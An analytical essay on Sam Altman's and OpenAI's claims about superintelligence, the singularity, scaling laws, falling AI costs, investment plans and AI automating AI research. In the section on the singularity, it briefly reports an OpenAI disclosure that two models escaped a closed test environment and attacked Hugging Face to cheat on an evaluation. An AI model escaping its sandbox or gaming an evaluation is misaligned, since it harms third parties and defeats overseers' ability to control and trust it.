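# Sam Altman and OpenAI on superintelligence and faster scientific discovery

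## What Altman and OpenAI claim

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Since September 2024 he has argued in essays on his blog and in many interviews that AI will soon exceed human intelligence and that faster scientific progress may be its greatest benefit.

The argument depends on a few terms that people in the field use loosely. Altman uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. *Superintelligence* is AI that is smarter than people on many important dimensions. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. The *singularity*, an older and vaguer idea, is a point at which machines drive change faster than people can follow or predict it. *Takeoff* is the rapid rise in AI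 ability that would lead there. *Compute* is the computation used to train or run a model.

Altman and OpenAI's combined claim is that more compute makes AI models more intelligent, more intelligent models speed up AI research so that better models arrive sooner, and those models then speed up the rest of science. A reader could accept part of this and reject the rest. More compute could keep making models more intelligent for years without the models contributing much to AI research. And even if models transform AI research, most of which happens on computers, slow experiments might still limit progress in biology.

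### The three essays

Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. He wrote that AI had progressed recently because "deep learning worked". Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, and he argued that the results improve predictably as compute and data grow. He based his best-known forecast on this trend: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". He added that it might take longer. According to The Decoder's summary of the essay, AI might eventually make scientific discoveries on its own. Altman predicted that achievements such as fixing the climate and "the discovery of all of physics" would one day be commonplace.

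The date 2,000 days after the essay was published is in March 2030, and 3,000 days after is in December 2032. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, treated 3,000 as the minimum and noted that the phrase could mean anything short of 10,000 days, which would end in February 2052. He saw no firm date in the forecast because Altman qualified it with "possible" and "may take longer". He is right that nobody could show for decades that the forecast was false. Still, most readers probably took it to mean the early 2030s, and Altman's later dates have been at least as early as that.

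In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman also argued on economic grounds that intelligence grows with the resources spent on it, that a given level of AI gets cheaper every year, and that extra intelligence is so valuable that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. He then asked readers to imagine a software-engineering agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would be surprisingly bad at some things and would not have the biggest new ideas. He asked readers to imagine 1,000 or 1 million such agents in every field of knowledge work.

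In this picture, science speeds up because there are many AI colleagues, not because each one is brilliant. This mechanism is more modest than superintelligence and easier to check. Altman expected scientific progress to become much faster, and thought this might matter more than every other effect of AGI, but he did not explain how a million junior AI colleagues who lack the biggest ideas would produce the breakthroughs.

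*The Gentle Singularity* followed on 10 June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Altman now described the change as under way rather than possible. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he began, referring to the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. His evidence was that people already used AI tools to find scientific insights and to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without human help. He reasoned that if AI could do a decade of research in a year, the rate of progress would obviously be different. He also described other loops, in which revenue from AI funds more data centres and robots might one day build more robots and chip factories.

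The word "larval" suggests that the process will mature. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off runaway improvement. The present case would be different if the share of the work that people still have to do fell steadily, but Altman gave no measure of that share in this essay.

Altman wrote that exponential progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve", and that living through it would probably be "impressive but manageable". The first claim is mathematically sound. A quantity that doubles every year gains as much in the coming year as it has gained in its whole history, so from any point on the curve, growth looks steep ahead and flat behind.

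Whether people can cope with such a curve depends on how long one doubling takes compared with the time they need to retrain or to pass a law. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the curve need not stay exponential. For example, if the first doubling took twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Physical limits would stop this long before that point, but this case shows a tension in the essay, because stronger self-improvement weakens the case for a gentle transition.

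### How the words have moved

Altman's claims about AGI have changed the most. In late 2024 he guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people expect and "matter much less". In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he called that a "spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that many medium-sized breakthroughs were still needed.

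In September 2026 OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era", International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Two months later, at a conference held by the news company Semafor, Altman said it was hard to draw a clear line for AGI. A clip of his answer spread online as an announcement that OpenAI had built AGI, an error that the Chinese financial site 金融界 corrected in *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026).

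These statements can be reconciled if AGI is a broad zone, which a company can be near, at the edge of and inside within a single year. But then AGI cannot serve as a milestone. The term has also had a contractual meaning. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that he did not intend his loose usage to change the definitions in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft.

Altman has come closer to giving a test for superintelligence. He told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", which would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying he would be very surprised if models could not do things beyond human ability by 2030. The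 test is useful but hard to apply, since somebody has to decide how long people must have failed at a problem before it counts as one they cannot solve alone. It also makes the claim that superintelligence will help science partly true by definition, because AI that makes discoveries beyond people would necessarily help science. When such AI will arrive and how much of science it will affect remain open questions.

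Altman and OpenAI have also used other measures of superintelligence. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). This measures total capacity, so a very large number of middling models might meet it. OpenAI set a much higher bar in a policy report of April 2026. Under that standard, superintelligence must outperform the smartest people even when they use AI, according to *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026).

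"We are now, like, in the singularity", Altman said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026. ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that he had waited for it all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an evaluation. For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group about the incident. Jackson replied that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself.

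Altman evidently meant something milder. In the same interview, which 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he described a continuous exponential with no single turning point. That month he also judged AGI to be very close but not yet reached, according to 龙玥, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. By his account, then, the singularity had begun before AGI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, predicted the opposite order, with human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and machines around 2045. By 6 December 2026, less than five months after saying the singularity had begun, Altman was describing it as about to begin. He said on a podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*.

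Recursive self-improvement is the term Altman has used most consistently. In June 2025 he distinguished AI that helps researchers from AI that improves itself on its own. According to 金融界, he drew the same distinction at the Semafor conference, saying that OpenAI uses its own AI to develop the next models faster but has "absolutely not" let AI design and improve its successors without human supervision.

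### The essays as forecasts

Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote in a Substack post that of the executives who announce the singularity, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, an article in The Week, quotes the post and reports that Marcus thinks the singularity has not arrived under any definition, because there is no age of abundance and people can still switch the systems off. Altman's changing use of the term AGI supports the complaint about definitions. Like Altman, Marcus doubts that there will be one magic moment, but he disagrees about speed and doesn't expect a singularity this decade.

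Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further, arguing that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines both climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If so, "smarter than people" is not one threshold, and a date for crossing it has no clear meaning. This objection applies more to general talk of superintelligence than to the Die Welt test, because people can check a discovery without ranking humans and machines by intelligence.

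Marcus and Altman had already clashed on the day after *The Gentle Singularity* came out. Marcus accused Altman of making ever bigger promises and compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos misled its investors. Altman pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and wrote, "we deliver". Marcus replied that he objected only to the hype, not the product. Wilkins recounts the exchange in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Marcus's argument is stronger, because a popular chatbot is evidence that OpenAI can build a useful product but is little evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

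The other common charge is self-interest. *The Intelligence Age* appeared while OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion and just before a debate at the UN General Assembly. Siegler read it as a "self-serving" call for governments to help with power and infrastructure, though he liked much of the message. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the economics writer James Pethokoukis called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". He saw the June 2025 essay as a response to public fear, at a time when a Pew survey found that 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts. He found the "gentle" part plausible because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity, but he doubted the short timeline. In mid-2025 he found support for it in chief executives' statements and investment flows, but not in economic data, business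 adoption or market prices.

Someone with a stake in a claim can still be right, so the charge of self-interest is a reason to look for evidence that does not come from OpenAI. The charge is strongest against Altman's claim that there is no reason for investment to stop, because he made it while asking for investment.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Altman's forecast at face value and asked whether it was consistent. Altman expected wonders by 2035 that are hard even to imagine, but he also expected people to still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so the reassurance amounts to saying that people will be alive. He also rejected the argument that people will adapt because they have adapted before. People remained the most capable agents after earlier tools arrived, he argued, but by definition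 they would not after superintelligence, and they cannot adapt to a change that kills them. Altman's plan was to solve alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want it to pursue) and then spread superintelligence widely. Mowshowitz objected that Altman gave no method for the first step and that the two steps conflict, because an AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants cannot also let each user direct it freely.

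Altman's answer, as far as he has one, is that large changes soon feel ordinary: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". The Turing test is a fair example. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalled how the popular version of the test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on. In August 2026 Altman admitted that after GPT-4 he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry and had underestimated how slowly people and companies change. He still handled email by copying and pasting instead of leaving the work to OpenAI's coding agent, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026).

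This supports the claim that the change is gentle, but weakens the claim that it is fast. It also does not answer the objection about control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, observed that everything still seems the same to someone falling into a black hole as they cross the event horizon. Life could likewise feel normal after the point of no return.

By the end of 2026 Altman had conceded part of this himself. In June 2025 he had expressed the wish that humanity might scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that in December 2026 Altman said his confidence in full RSI going well for people was "not super-high" and that it would need limits on how fast and how far it goes. A week earlier, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president,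 Greg Brockman, had called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The smooth progress he had predicted now depends at least partly on limits that do not exist yet. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men left open where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to a company that did not.

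## The premise that intelligence can be bought and gets cheaper

Altman bases his argument that money buys intelligence on the three economic claims in *Three Observations*. The first two concern what intelligence costs, and researchers have measured versions of both. The third concerns what intelligence is worth. It is close to conjecture, and Altman's conclusion about investment depends on it.

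### Intelligence as a logarithm

Altman's first claim is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". As a formula, this is *I* = *k* · log₁₀(*R*), where *I* is intelligence, *R* is the resources spent (training compute, data and the compute used to run the model), and *k* is the constant amount that intelligence rises each time *R* is multiplied by ten. Suppose *k* is 1 and *R* is in dollars. Then $100 million buys an intelligence of 8, $1 billion buys 9 and $10 billion buys 10. Going from 8 to 9 costs an extra $900 million, and going from 9 to 10 costs an extra $9 billion.

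Altman's evidence is the *scaling laws*, measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. OpenAI researchers published a well-known set in 2020. They found that *test loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as compute (*C*) grows, in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that halving the loss at that rate takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. If data is the limit instead, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much data.

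The 2020 result measures test loss, not intelligence, so whether it supports Altman's formula depends on how loss is converted into intelligence. The formula follows exactly if intelligence is defined as minus the logarithm of the loss. But if it is defined as one divided by the loss, which is Ord's measure of accuracy, intelligence grows as the 20th root of compute rather than as its logarithm. Benchmark scores often rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as those of OpenAI's o1 model did on a hard school mathematics contest, but they must flatten as they approach 100%. Nobody has shown that ten points on a mathematics test equal ten points on a biology test. The evidence supports the weaker claim that multiplying the inputs has brought steady, predictable gains on many measures. Altman's statement that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money" and keep gaining goes beyond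 the amounts anyone has tried.

Ord's main objection is that a logarithmic law means diminishing returns. Computer scientists usually see a need for exponentially more resources as a sign of brute force. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect more than a visible improvement for that money. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that researchers had used a million times the compute to halve the error once. Halving it again would take another million times as much, he said, and by the third halving, "probably it's game over".

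The usual reply is that better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute. Ord cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year, while algorithmic improvements have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three a year. Together they multiply *effective compute* by about 12 a year, slightly more than one step in Altman's formula (log₁₀ 12 ≈ 1.08). Ord answers that better algorithms only lower the law's constant factor and don't change its shape.

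He is right about any single improvement. But under a logarithmic law, a constant that falls by a factor of three every year produces steady progress. If training compute stopped growing tomorrow and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, models would still gain about half a step a year (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48), which is less than half the current rate. So the disagreement is about whether the efficiency gains will continue, which can't be inferred from the scaling laws. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that hardware, algorithms and systems must all keep improving for progress to continue, because otherwise the physical burden of each new gain becomes too great.

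### Old abilities get cheaper, new ones get dearer

Altman's second claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. As an example, he wrote that the price per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 16 months, that is about 43-fold a year (150^(12/16)), much faster than his tenfold rule. He describes Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, which is equivalent to 1.6-fold a year.

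The example seems to name the wrong model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50 on its release in May 2024, a fivefold drop. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released that July, cost $0.26, a 144-fold drop from GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini matched or beat GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions but scored below it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

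By November 2025 OpenAI called 40-fold a year "a reasonable estimate" of how fast the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen over the last few years. Epoch AI found the same rate for the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of science questions. Across six benchmarks, though, it found yearly falls from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the ability, and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. In 2024 the investment firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) had estimated a fall of about tenfold a year, because the price of matching GPT-3's score on the MMLU benchmark had fallen a thousandfold in three years.

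Price per token can mislead because newer *reasoning models* write out long chains of working before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens models actually used to estimate how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on the PhD-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. On a software engineering test, they estimated a fall of nearly 5-fold, but with so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they estimated that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year.

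Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, and the second rate is no faster than Altman's version of Moore's law. The gap is probably due in large part to Du tracking prices by market tier, because the models sold in each tier keep getting better. For a fixed level of ability, Altman's tenfold rule is at the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, and OpenAI's 40-fold figure looks too high to apply generally.

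Although the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They explain that if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record costs ten times as much as before. When they held cost fixed, about half of the apparent progress on the science questions disappeared, though the effect was much smaller in mathematics and software. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task on a set of visual puzzles in late 2024. Ord thought a person would solve one for less than $5.

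Altman's hopes for science depend more on the newest abilities than on old ones, so the rising cost at the frontier matters to his argument. But the price of a new ability may not stay high. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of any given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. A university department might soon be able to afford to attempt a discovery that only the richest laboratory can afford to attempt at first.

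### What extra intelligence is worth

Altman argues that even if each step in intelligence costs ten times more than the last, it is worth continuing to invest because the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". His conclusion about investment depends on something like this being true.

Suppose that value grows exponentially with intelligence, so that *V* = *e*^(*aI*), where *a* sets how steeply it grows. Substituting the formula for *I* gives *V* = *R*^(*ak*/ln 10). The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving a power of the money spent. Value grows faster than spending only if *ak*/ln 10 is greater than 1, meaning each tenfold increase in spending raises value more than tenfold. The table starts from a case where $1 billion of spending creates $2 billion of value.

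| Spending | Value if each step adds $2 billion | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value if each step multiplies it by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| $100 billion | $6 billion | $50 billion | $800 billion |

When value rises only linearly with intelligence, spending soon exceeds it. Even when value rises exponentially, as in the third column, the investor still loses money at $100 billion. Altman's term "super-exponential" is a stronger claim. Value that grew faster than any exponential would eventually exceed spending, whatever the constants, but perhaps only at a budget that nobody has.

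Altman gave no data for this claim. It could hold for some kinds of work, because a small gain in reliability can turn a useless system into a useful one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it completes the chain 90% of the time. Ord also accepts that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, which he notes would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. But a steep rise at one threshold does not show that value keeps rising steeply after it.

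OpenAI's revenue offers a rough check on Altman's claim. The company took in $13 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (Babu and Rooprai, 2026). The cost of running its models rose fourfold that year, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. Revenue therefore grew more slowly than the costs counted in that margin, the opposite of what Altman's claim would lead an investor to hope for. This is weak evidence, because it covers one company for one year and revenue leaves out whatever users gain beyond what they pay. Altman wrote about value to society, but investors can only recover the part that a company manages to charge for. Falling prices make this harder, because a company has little time to earn back what it spent if a rival can sell the same ability for a tenth of the price a year later.

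### Will investment keep growing?

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion "over the next many years" (OpenAI, 2025). (Data centre capacity is usually given as the electrical power it draws.) He also hoped to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week, at about $20 billion per gigawatt, but said that OpenAI was not yet committing to this. That would mean spending about $1 trillion a year, at less than half the cost per gigawatt of the existing commitments.

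Later figures have moved in both directions. In February 2026, Babu and Rooprai reported a target of about $600 billion for compute through 2030. The earlier $1.4 trillion had no end date, so some of it may fall after 2030, and the cut may be smaller than it looks. The projection rose to $750 billion in July, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, but that figure may count more kinds of infrastructure. In November, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and reached $614 billion through 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Delays or cancellations would lower the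 total.

OpenAI cannot pay for this from its own income. Stan reports that the company expected to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, even though partners would finance much of the construction and revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Some partners have become more careful. In August 2026, the chip maker Nvidia reduced a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

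On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100 index was heading for a one-day loss of more than $2 trillion in market value, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 9%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Investors worried about financing, construction delays, the returns on AI spending, and politics. Two days earlier the Democrats had won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data centre construction, and voters had approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI responded by promising communities, among other things, to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades that its data centres need. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could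 put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028.

A fall in share prices does not refute a scaling law, because models could go on improving as Altman predicts while the companies that build them lose money. His forecast about investment has not failed yet either. He wrote only that he saw no reason for investment to stop "in the near future", and OpenAI's own spending plans were still rising 17 months later. But the events of autumn 2026 revealed reasons it might stop that his essay left out, such as lenders' caution and voters' objections to data centers.

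The size of the economy also limits how far spending can grow. Ten times Bernstein's peak figure for OpenAI would be $1.8 trillion a year, and a hundred times would be $18 trillion, more than half of what the American economy now produces in a year. Those two tenfold increases are only two more steps in Altman's formula. Spending can't grow exponentially for much longer than that, so any later progress would have to come almost entirely from greater efficiency.

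## AI that does AI research: the 2026 intern and the 2028 researcher

If spending cannot keep growing exponentially, later progress has to come from research that improves efficiency, and OpenAI plans to have AI do much of that research. The plan has public deadlines, so it is easier to check than Altman's forecasts of superintelligence.

### The loop and its deadlines

Epoch AI sorts the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks, and OpenAI uses the same phases to track what its agents do. Researchers decide what to work on, design an experiment, build the code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyze the results, and communicate them to colleagues, who then decide what to try next. Suppose a team suspects that a new mix of training data would make a model better at chemistry. They have to choose this idea over others, plan a fair comparison, write the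 code, train some small models, check whether the difference is real, and persuade the people building the next large model to use the new mix.

An AI model that writes the code in an hour instead of a week shortens the build phase. The next model arrives a little sooner, and if it is also better, it may take over the debugging of training runs or part of the analysis. This is roughly the stage Altman calls "larval" self-improvement, in which people still choose the goals and connect the phases. In full RSI, AI would carry out all six phases and start the next round itself.

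OpenAI announced two targets in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that models could already do tasks that take people about five hours. He expected AI "research interns" by September 2026 that would use a lot of compute and meaningfully speed up the company's researchers. He expected "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028 that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called both targets plausible and added that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

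When presenting the targets, neither man said how long a task the intern should be able to handle. Months later, in March 2026, Pachocki described the intern as a system for tasks "that would take a person a few days", The Decoder reported. OpenAI judged the goal met months after that.

The wording of the 2028 goal has softened. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in June that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In September the company described an automated researcher that works "under human supervision".

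Supervision is compatible with full automation, since a person can oversee work without doing any of it. Automating a significant fraction of research is a weaker goal. OpenAI could meet it with people still doing half the research, but that would speed up progress far less than full automation would.

### How OpenAI judged the intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

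The figure that drew most attention was that the research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves in it, so a single agent running round the clock counts as three. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, which several agents can accumulate by running at the same time. In Fortune, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) interprets the ratio as more than three days of research output per human day, though it measures only running time.

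Spending has the same weakness as a measure. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June before it rose sharply in late July. He guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the jump suggests that researchers found the new model much more useful, but it doesn't show how much faster their research went.

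The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its compute supply had grown greatly over the same period, so the increase cannot be credited to agents alone.

Success on real assignments is better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, counting only cases with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Yet in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. This does not contradict OpenAI's verdict, since an intern can need help. But the evidence is incomplete, because OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days and its text gives no results for tasks longer than four to eight hours.

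Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This measure probably understates their role in planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Outside tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best independent evidence on how well they handle long tasks. It gives models a large set of mostly software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable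 answers.

Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, so the result supports the "few days" in OpenAI's definition, at least for tasks of this kind and at a 50% failure rate. If the trend held until March 2028, horizons would double between four and five more times and reach almost 600 hours. That would be more than three months of full-time work, which is long enough for many research projects.

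The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal multiples of the time a task takes people mean equal steps in difficulty for AI. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. His finding makes some of the early growth in time horizons look less impressive, but gives no reason to discount the recent growth beyond 30 minutes.

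A larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to research, which has no answer key. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That week OpenAI disclosed that its models do worse on employees' real assignments than on METR's original tasks.

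*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's own authors grade the result. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question. Still, the results fit OpenAI's own account, in which agents do much of the building and troubleshooting while people set the priorities and judge the ideas.

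None of these tests measures how much faster a company's research goes overall. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup in November 2026 at under 4%.

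They now expect that in 2027 there will be AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This sets a higher bar than OpenAI's goal for 2028, at an earlier date. But the METR estimate was the biggest reason they changed their minds, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

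### A decade of research in a year

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* of doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month", a 10-fold or 120-fold speed-up. Whether either is feasible depends on how much of the work AI does not speed up.

Let *p* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole process then goes faster by

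*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-day process ten times faster, that work takes 8 days instead of 80. The other 20 days don't change, so the whole process finishes about 3.6 times faster, in 28 days.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
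| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Achieving a decade of progress in a year requires the share of work that AI doesn't speed up to be at most 10%, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Achieving it in a month requires that share to be below 1%. The softer goal of June 2026 would fall well short of either. If AI did half of the research and people did the rest at their old pace, progress could at most double. By the same formula, a company would get a 1.7-fold speed-up if AI made about 46% of its work ten times faster.

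Thomas Kwa of METR has applied this kind of reasoning to programming at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, their useful output could at most double even if coding took no time. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A survey by METR (2026) fits the general idea, though. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR thinks even these estimates may be too high.

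Compute is the bottleneck AI researchers mention most readily. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, they also listed real-world data and the time experiments take to run. Most of the time small experiments take is spent coding them, so agents help a lot with these. But some algorithms work only at large scale, and many small tests won't find them. Pachocki himself has written that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, a million automated researchers sharing the same data centre would achieve much less than their number suggests.

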